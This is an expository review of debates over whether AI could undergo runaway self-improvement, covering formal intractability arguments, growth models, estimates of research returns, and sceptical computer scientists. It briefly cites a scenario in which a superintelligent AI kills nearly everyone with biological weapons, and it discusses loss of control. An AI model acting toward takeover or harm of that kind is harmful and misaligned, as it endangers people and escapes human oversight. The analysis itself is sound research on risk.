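In 2024 Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* with Guest and other colleagues. The paper claims a formal proof that creating human-level AI by learning from human data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic amount of resources is enough.

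They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under highly idealized conditions and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, and the pairs come from a distribution D. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm A whose description is no longer than some limit K. With non-negligible probability, the algorithm she finds must satisfy

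Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all available behaviours, B_s is the subset that would be suitably human-like in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the problem. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. The extra term ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some power of *n*. So the algorithm only has to do noticeably better than chance, which doesn't require it to be much like a person.

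The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives samples of strings *x*, each with a label *y* that is 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

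If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. She would give it the samples, with each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and test the algorithm it returned on fresh samples. If a perfect short program exists, the algorithm should beat chance. If no such program exists, the algorithm will fail the test. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learning method exists.

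In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Olivia Guest argue that the sun will die out before we create AGI by machine learning. They call any system that companies can build in the short term a "decoy", which may trick us into seeing a human-like mind where there is none.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in the proof. He explains that the letter D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in real situations in the informal account, but for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof itself. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the peculiar distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case the reduction fails. If the method must handle every distribution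 that can be sampled efficiently, the proof works, but it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

He illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting images into bright and dark ones, which is trivial.

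Could someone repair it? Guerzhoy sees three obstacles:

- Someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, and it is highly structured. Records of human chess moves, for example, mostly obey the rules of chess.
- Every learning method has built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, which can make a particular problem easy even if blind search would be hopeless. Image networks succeeded partly for this reason.
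- One could look for some unlearnable part of human behaviour, such as messages that people encrypt with a secret key. But it would have to be a part that anybody cares about learning.

Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown human-level AI to be unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable. The closest thing to a defence is a point van Rooij made online before Guerzhoy's paper appeared, that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows countless distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. In their later article, van Rooij and Guest present the theorem as established and don't mention his objection.

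Guerzhoy seems clearly right about the gap, and the AI of 2026 makes it look wider. Language models trained on human text do far better than random guessing across an enormous range of situations. This can't refute the theorem, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows as problems get larger, which no finite set of results can settle. But it does suggest that human behaviour is much easier to learn than the worst case. Van Rooij and Guest allow that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and they could count today's successes among these, but that category is getting very large. The theorem also covers only human-like behaviour learned from human examples. A system that taught itself mathematics by checking its own proofs could become superhuman without resembling a person much.

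### Is intelligence one quantity?

Some critics accept that machines can be capable but object to the word "general". The mathematical form of this objection rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which Guerzhoy also mentions. Averaged over every possible task, all learning algorithms have the same expected error, so an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do badly on others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "general learning" has no meaning until somebody specifies a distribution of tasks. This is correct, but it barely weakens the forecasts, because "general" can simply mean good at the tasks that come up in our world. Most of the tasks in that average are random noise that nobody would want to learn, and the theorems apply to people too.

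An intelligence explosion seems to require a single quantity that keeps increasing. But what we call intelligence may be a collection of different abilities, each suited to certain problems and limited by something different, in which case there is no such quantity. The philosopher Jesse Prinz was among the contributors to the 2012 symposium who argued along these lines in response to Chalmers, and Hanson thought the abilities of whole societies matter more than those of individual minds.

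Chalmers anticipated this objection in his original paper, where he said that the argument does not depend on the concept of intelligence. It requires only a capacity that machines can use to build machines with more of it, and that correlates loosely with the other abilities we care about. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. Whether that skill would keep increasing from one generation of machines to the next is a question about growth, which critics can dispute without defining intelligence.

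This old disagreement became a public quarrel on September 20, 2026, when Alexander, exasperated by some social media posts, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, where he called debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and set out four arguments instead. The first was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

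Alexander replied in October that his argument doesn't require anything so ambitious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just below human level. He also listed occasions since 2019 when, by his account, Pinker doubted that the next models would be much better.

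Alexander's most effective point comes from psychology, Pinker's own field. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they call *g* and one Pinker has written about approvingly. Alexander cites studies that find similar patterns in rats and primates and across animal species, and he sees one in AI too. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without being specifically trained for those skills.

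Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in late November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) credits Pinker for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, but faults him for taking fifty pages to say it. She observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, so their real disagreement is over what kind of thing AI is.

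Alexander has the stronger argument about whether machines will surpass people. A correlation between abilities doesn't prove that there is one underlying substance, since newer models get more computing power and more data of every kind, which could raise all their scores together. But forecasters don't need to know why the scores rise together, because a machine that was better than people at each of a thousand separate jobs would transform the world even if the jobs had nothing in common.

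Pinker's best point is about knowledge, and *g* doesn't answer it. A correlation can be used to rank minds, but not to determine how much a mind far above the top of the ranking could achieve by thought alone. AI has advanced most spectacularly in mathematics, which requires almost no new observations. A drug has to be tested in patients, so an AI could be far beyond any human mathematician and still have to wait for the results of a five-year trial. It might design better trials and need fewer of them, so the limit isn't fixed, but the need for observations is a good reason to expect superhuman ability to arrive unevenly and to stop well short of omniscience.

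## Does the argument for runaway self-improvement survive its critics?

Chalmers and Bostrom made the best-known arguments for runaway self-improvement, and neither holds up well. Thorstad showed that each assumes much of the growth it is supposed to prove. Defenders have since rebuilt the case around a model from the economics of research, whose outcome depends almost entirely on one ratio. Estimates of that ratio fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway improvement, so it is still possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

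### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Good's argument implies a series of ever better machines, but the total improvement can still be limited. If the first machine improves on its designers by 10%, the second improves on the first by 5%, the third on the second by 2.5%, and so on, no machine will be more than about 21% better than the original designers.

Chalmers closed this gap with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can then design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, so the gains never shrink. As evidence, he compared Turing with an average person. He considered the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance.

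Even if the thesis is true, it implies only steady percentage growth. At 10% per generation of machines, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. Whether that is an explosion depends on whether a generation lasts a week or two years.

Bostrom's framework is more flexible. It distinguishes optimisation power, which is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, from recalcitrance, which is the effort needed to add each further unit of intelligence.

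rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A more intelligent system contributes more design effort of its own. With constant recalcitrance this produces only exponential growth, so Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. If I is the system's intelligence, c a constant human effort and k a constant that sets the pace, then

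dI/dt = k(c + I)I

Suppose that people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Thorstad reports that, counting from when the system's effort equals theirs, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and reaches infinity at 18. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so the model must break down before then, but Bostrom thought it highly likely that the real transition would take between minutes and years.

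### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to distrust growth assumptions like these.

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It isn't enough that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations suggest it.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Research resembles fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort grew to make up for an eighteenfold fall in productivity. Handing the research to machines doesn't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in the researchers.
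3. One bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm but not the last tenth, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware adds slow steps of its own, such as mining materials and building factories.
4. Physical limits close off some routes. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they overheat if they draw too much energy, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
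5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have bought roughly linear gains in performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent.

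He also warns against extending a curve just because it has fitted so far. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

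The population example is a good warning, but a growth model that eventually fails can still be right about most of the growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that hyperbolic growth may last only a short time and yet cover a very large range of capabilities. If AI capabilities grew hyperbolically by a thousandfold and then levelled off, the forecasters would have been right about the part that matters most. The bottleneck argument has a similar weakness. Even if bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its current speed, it would still make a decade of progress in a year.

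Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's Turing example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate through dozens of rounds. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability, but then Turing's machines would need to have had some, and it isn't clear that they did.

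Bostrom offered five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but too weak. Engineers might quickly streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, feed a system far more text, or run it on better hardware, but none of these gives a reason to think the gains would continue for long. The other two, a single brilliant software insight and a switch to more general reasoning, mostly restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

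In his case for hyperbolic growth, Bostrom asked readers to suppose that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, about in line with Moore's law and software progress. But effort on chips had risen enormously, and greater capacity is not the same as greater intelligence. Thorstad concludes that the historical record, read correctly, points to rising recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent.

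These criticisms defeat the arguments but don't show that the conclusion is false, and Thorstad seems to have moved towards that narrower claim. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published abstract.

### A smaller claim

*Rebooting the Singularity*, the reply by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which keeps the ambitious growth assumptions, from a weak one, which requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think the arguments for the weak version are much better and that it is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* makes a similar distinction. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement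 could, within a short time, change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

Most of the five reasons are less persuasive against the weak version of the argument. The size of atoms and the problem of overheating limit progress, but a burst of progress may end well short of that limit. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge".

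Thorstad notes, though, that anyone who predicts catastrophe without a full singularity has more to prove. Slower growth gives rival projects time to compete and everyone else time to react, and a less powerful AI may be unable to destroy humanity even if it tries. The weak version is nearly as worrying only if the burst of growth makes AI powerful enough, so the argument still depends on how much growth to expect.

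### When research pays for itself

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, with a model of growth that descends from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. A simple form of it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R stays constant and β is above zero, A's percentage growth slows, so the equation already includes the effect that Thorstad illustrates with his fishing pond.

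Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, which makes R proportional to A. With suitable units,

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

If λ equals β, growth is exponential. The growth rate rises only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When r exceeds 1, each round of research produces more than enough extra AI labour to carry out the next, harder round.

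Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.87 if β is 0.8, so the doublings speed up, and about 1.19 if β is 1.25, so they slow down.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
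| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 70 months | 295 months |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | about 93 months | infinite |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes under six years in one and almost twenty-five in the other.

Diminishing returns alone therefore can't refute runaway self-improvement, as Thorstad's own example illustrates. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind Moore's law grew about eighteenfold, or roughly four doublings, while hardware capacity doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5. Hardware was not going to improve explosively, because transistors can't do research and chips need factories, but the returns were far above the threshold even as ideas became much harder to find.

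The economists Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that the 2020 study behind the Moore's law figures relies on a particular definition of an idea for its finding that research productivity is falling everywhere. The study defines ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant rate of growth. By that standard, researchers have to add ever more transistors to a chip just to count as equally productive.

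*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) overlooks the difference between diminishing returns and a low r. It notes that frontier labs' spending on computing and data has grown at least as fast as capability, and concludes that this refutes the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. But as long as people do most of the research, the model predicts rising costs for any β above zero, whether r is 0.8 or 5.

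### How large is r?

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of some output by the growth rate of the research that went into it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for the whole American economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research inputs by 5.15%. The result is about 0.27, far below the threshold, though r is higher for software.

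Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the published estimates for software and added one of his own:

| What the estimate measures | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
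| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The figure for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to a runaway. But it covers a period when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing, and it is hard to know how much each contributed to the progress.

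The numbers in *Rebooting the Singularity* also needed correction. A reader who compared a draft with Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's results found the lower end of one interval printed as 0.082 instead of 0.82. The reader also questioned a value of 1.51 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, because the median in the source was 1.077. Kirk-Giannini accepted the first correction. He said he had meant to use simple ratios of growth rates throughout, because he trusts them more than the elaborate statistical model, but had mistakenly included a figure of 1.58 from that model that should have been 1.66.

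None of these errors changes the conclusion, but the gap between 1.51 and 1.077 shows how much the answer depends on the method.

If research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, from the data, but not the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data on the American economy contain about as much information on the separate exponents as 3 independent observations would. The separate values matter because r determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, r is still 1.25, but the infinite series of doublings takes about 179 months instead of 93.

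### Does a thousand copies make a thousand researchers?

The model assumes that doubling AI labour is as good as doubling the number of researchers. The reader who checked the numbers objected that copies of one AI are nothing like a group of people with different training and ideas. The reader added that accuracy on a task typically rises only linearly as computing power rises exponentially.

Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so accuracy on any one task is the wrong comparison. He also imagined duplicating a talented researcher, Ava. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones. Copying her would also avoid the weaker candidates a company has to settle for as it hires more people. The reader accepted that a few Avas would help but thought a company staffed entirely by them would produce groupthink, because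 they would all share her blind spots.

Thorstad's fifth reason has the most force here. Suppose R grows as A^γ, where γ (gamma) equals 1 if extra copies lose none of their value. Growth then accelerates only if γλ exceeds β. In the case where β is 0.8, this means a tenfold increase in AI labour must have the effect of more than about 6.3 times as many researchers. That seems achievable for work that divides easily into separate experiments, but less so for choosing a research direction. If research effort depended only on how clever each copy was, and cleverness rose with the logarithm of A, growth would eventually slow for any positive β.

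Tadepalli has the same worry about treating quantity as a substitute for quality. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per chip on tasks it has already learned, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Runaway self-improvement requires both to improve fast enough. If capability stalls, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck, and if efficiency stalls, AI has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

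He measures capability by the length of software tasks AI can complete, together with the distribution of task lengths in research. His central estimates put returns to capability at 3.45 and returns to efficiency at only 1.07, and both must exceed 1. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability, since the data are noisy and come from the past.

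His results weaken the bottleneck argument without defeating it. In his model, people always keep some tasks, but a runaway can still happen if their share of tasks shrinks quickly enough. So critics have to show that a bottleneck will persist, not just that one exists today.

### How long could it last?

A ratio above 1 does not guarantee a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that the usual equations implicitly assume that improvements feed back instantly, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. If each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each one adds. Capability could become infinite by a finite date only if the generations shortened toward zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Ord thinks this highly unlikely.

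That rules out Bostrom's infinity at month 18, but not explosive growth. If each generation adds the square of its current capability, then capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million in five generations of equal length. This isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it would look much the same to people living through it.

Returns can also fall as the easy improvements run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a threshold above which the boost that better AI gives to research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. A system can cross this threshold, accelerate for a while, and drop back below it as it nears the limits of a particular research approach. It can also cross the threshold before anyone notices, and more money, chips and people can produce very fast progress even below it. The shape of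 a benchmark curve, whether steep or smooth, is therefore weak evidence for or against a runaway.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, cites Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and expects friction to turn growth into an S-curve well before any singularity. The critics have largely won this point. The remaining disagreement is over how much AI will improve before growth levels off, and Thorstad's arguments provide little evidence on whether that happens after a tenfold improvement or a millionfold one.

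### More researchers on the same chips

The dispute now depends on whether AI labour can keep improving AI software fast enough when the number of chips stays fixed. The simple model assumes that it can, because it includes chips only for running AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments. A million AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so his 49% could be too generous.

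Software improvements may also depend on growing computing power in a less obvious way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many of them have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability C depends on algorithms A and training computing power T as

C = min(A, T) · T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until somebody buys more chips. If real AI development resembles this even loosely, r could have been well above 1 in the past and still fall below it when computing power stops growing. On the opposite reading, researchers looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected more chips every year. If the supply had been fixed, they might have found methods that made better use of it.

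Defenders can also object to the premise that computing power stays fixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, notes that computing power is likely to keep growing, which makes a model that assumes a fixed supply of chips conservative in that respect. The paper calls the evidence for returns above the threshold inconclusive, but treats such returns as plausible enough to prepare for.

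Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and assumed a return to research of 1. On that assumption, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstates the benefit. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

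Better data could narrow the disagreement considerably. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, more than knowing all his other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers but the same chips, or the reverse.

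## What do university computer scientists object to?

Computer scientists who criticize singularity forecasts often deny that skill at particular tasks will turn into skill at self-improvement, or that success in the laboratory will quickly change the world outside it. They seldom claim that machines can never match people. Much of what they wrote before 2020 about AI's abilities is now out of date. It is still unclear whether AI can do original AI research on its own, and it failed to do so in one careful test this year.

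### A panel of insiders

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panelists, including the prominent AI researchers Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

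Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and preferred to work on nearer problems, such as privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and criminals or hostile governments who might build AI into malware. Panelists still agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be useful, and some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely each version was.

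This is good evidence of what eminent researchers believed in 2009, but it offers almost no argument, because Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for the panel's comfort without giving them. They also didn't count the sceptics, whereas a later AAAI panel surveyed researchers in 2025. The most relevant fact they mention is that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason for scepticism only while progress stays slow. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman noted that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Horvitz meanwhile made the exercise permanent as a century-long project, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces back to the panel.

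### Better at a task, or better at learning?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He argued only against the idea that runaway exponential growth in its intelligence would follow.

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that forecasters confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. A program can learn to recognise speech without being able to improve the algorithm by which it learned. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had just transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but people had made every improvement to its algorithms. People, too, find it far easier to learn a new task than to become better at learning in general. Yampolskiy, who answered all six of Walsh's arguments, agreed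 that this was probably the strongest.

Walsh's observation is now out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at improving the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cautions that Anthropic commissioned the estimate, that METR attached substantial uncertainty to it, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

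So skill at tasks now feeds back into learning, which Walsh saw no reason to expect. But in the experiments, people chose the measure of success and a program scored each attempt. Walsh could still ask whether AI can do the parts of research that can't be scored.

His other five arguments are less persuasive:

- *A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess.* Speed alone isn't intelligence. Yampolskiy answers, not very convincingly, that nobody has tried training a dog for a thousand years. It is simpler to point out that forecasters want to speed up a system that can already do research, and a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster is nothing like a fast dog.
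- *Human intelligence isn't a special threshold.* This is probably true, but the threshold that matters is the ability to design AI, and until recently only people had it. Walsh replies that this assumes people are clever enough to start the process, which was a fair complaint in 2016.
- *Returns diminish.* Improvements that keep shrinking can add up to a limited total, as in Good's series of machines. Yampolskiy responds that 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … also has shrinking terms but grows without limit. He is right, although that sum needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, so it is hardly an explosion either. Neither he nor Walsh tries to measure how fast returns actually diminish.
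- *Physics or complexity may cap intelligence.* Walsh grants that there's no reason to think people are near the cap. He adds that there's little reason to think it is far above them.
- *Some problems defeat any computer.* They do, but a machine could be vastly more capable than people without solving them.

### Critics and the machines of their day

In *Communications of the ACM*, Dubhashi and Lappin criticized two books on the dangers of AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and one by the mathematician Olle Häggström. They found "a striking lack of engagement with the present state of technology" in both. They wrote that deep learning depended mostly on hand-labelled examples, worked on narrow tasks such as image recognition, and didn't run in a self-improvement loop. They judged the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and attributed the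 same view to most leading researchers without citing a survey.

All three descriptions were reasonable at the time but were out of date within a decade. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text, a single model can program, translate and do mathematics, and AI now contributes to its own development. Dubhashi and Lappin made a better point about evidence. They complained that the case for catastrophe rested on "mere logical possibility", whereas scientists understand climate change well enough to estimate the risk. They praised a paper by Dario Amodei and others for grounding its safety concerns in real machine learning. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, so critics can no longer easily claim that people who worry about superintelligence don't know the technology.

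François Chollet's objection depends less on the state of the technology. Chollet, then a researcher at Google rather than a university, created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. In a 2017 essay he argued that forecasters imagine intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow independently of its surroundings. He wrote that a mind develops for a particular body and environment, that a human brain in an octopus might not survive for long, and that children who grow up without human culture never acquire normal human abilities. He also used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist.

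MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) shows with coin tosses how one learner can be more general than another in spite of that theorem. Suppose a coin has come up heads M times and tails N times. A rule due to Laplace puts the probability that the next toss is heads at

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as 151/227, or about two thirds. A rule that always answers 73% is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for the rest. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, because she would notice if the results kept repeating heads, tails, tails.

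MIRI answered Chollet's point about the environment with AlphaGo Zero, a program that had just taught itself Go in three days. It reached a level far above any human without studying human games. This is a good answer for Go and mathematics, where a computer can check its own results, but Chollet's point still holds in fields where researchers have to wait for observations, which is the limit Pinker stressed.

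Rodney Brooks and Melanie Mitchell examined the mistakes people make when predicting AI. Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of seven errors in 2017. One is to assume that a machine that can do a task also has the knowledge a person who could do it would have. A machine that labels a photograph of people playing frisbee may be unable to answer whether a person can eat a frisbee. Another is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The storage in Apple's iPods doubled almost every year, but stopped doubling once it could hold all the music anyone wanted. Brooks also thought people badly overestimate how fast new technology spreads.

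In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell described four fallacies. People assume that progress on narrow tasks is a step towards general intelligence, and that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. They describe what programs do in flattering terms, such as "understanding". They also assume that intelligence is all in the brain, when it may also need a body. The first is now much less clearly a fallacy, because training language models on one narrow task, predicting text, produced fairly general abilities. The second is still clearly a fallacy, since AI that can help prove famous theorems still makes mistakes on trick questions that most people would see through.

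### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, turned the point about slow adoption into a whole theory in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They object to the picture of AI as a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, divides the process into four stages:

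1. *Invention.* Researchers develop new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. *Innovation.* Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. *Early adoption.* Some people begin to use the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. *Adaptation.* People and organisations change how they work to take advantage of them.

Economists call the last two stages together diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a breakthrough in the first doesn't set the pace of the others. A model may improve in months, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and find out where the model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay in safety-critical fields at decades. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, so high scores on competition mathematics are a poor guide to whether a model can take over the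 work of an accounting department.

In the second part of their argument, they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. They argue that people's power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, so a very capable AI need not be very powerful. Society can limit what an AI can do without first ensuring that it has the right goals.

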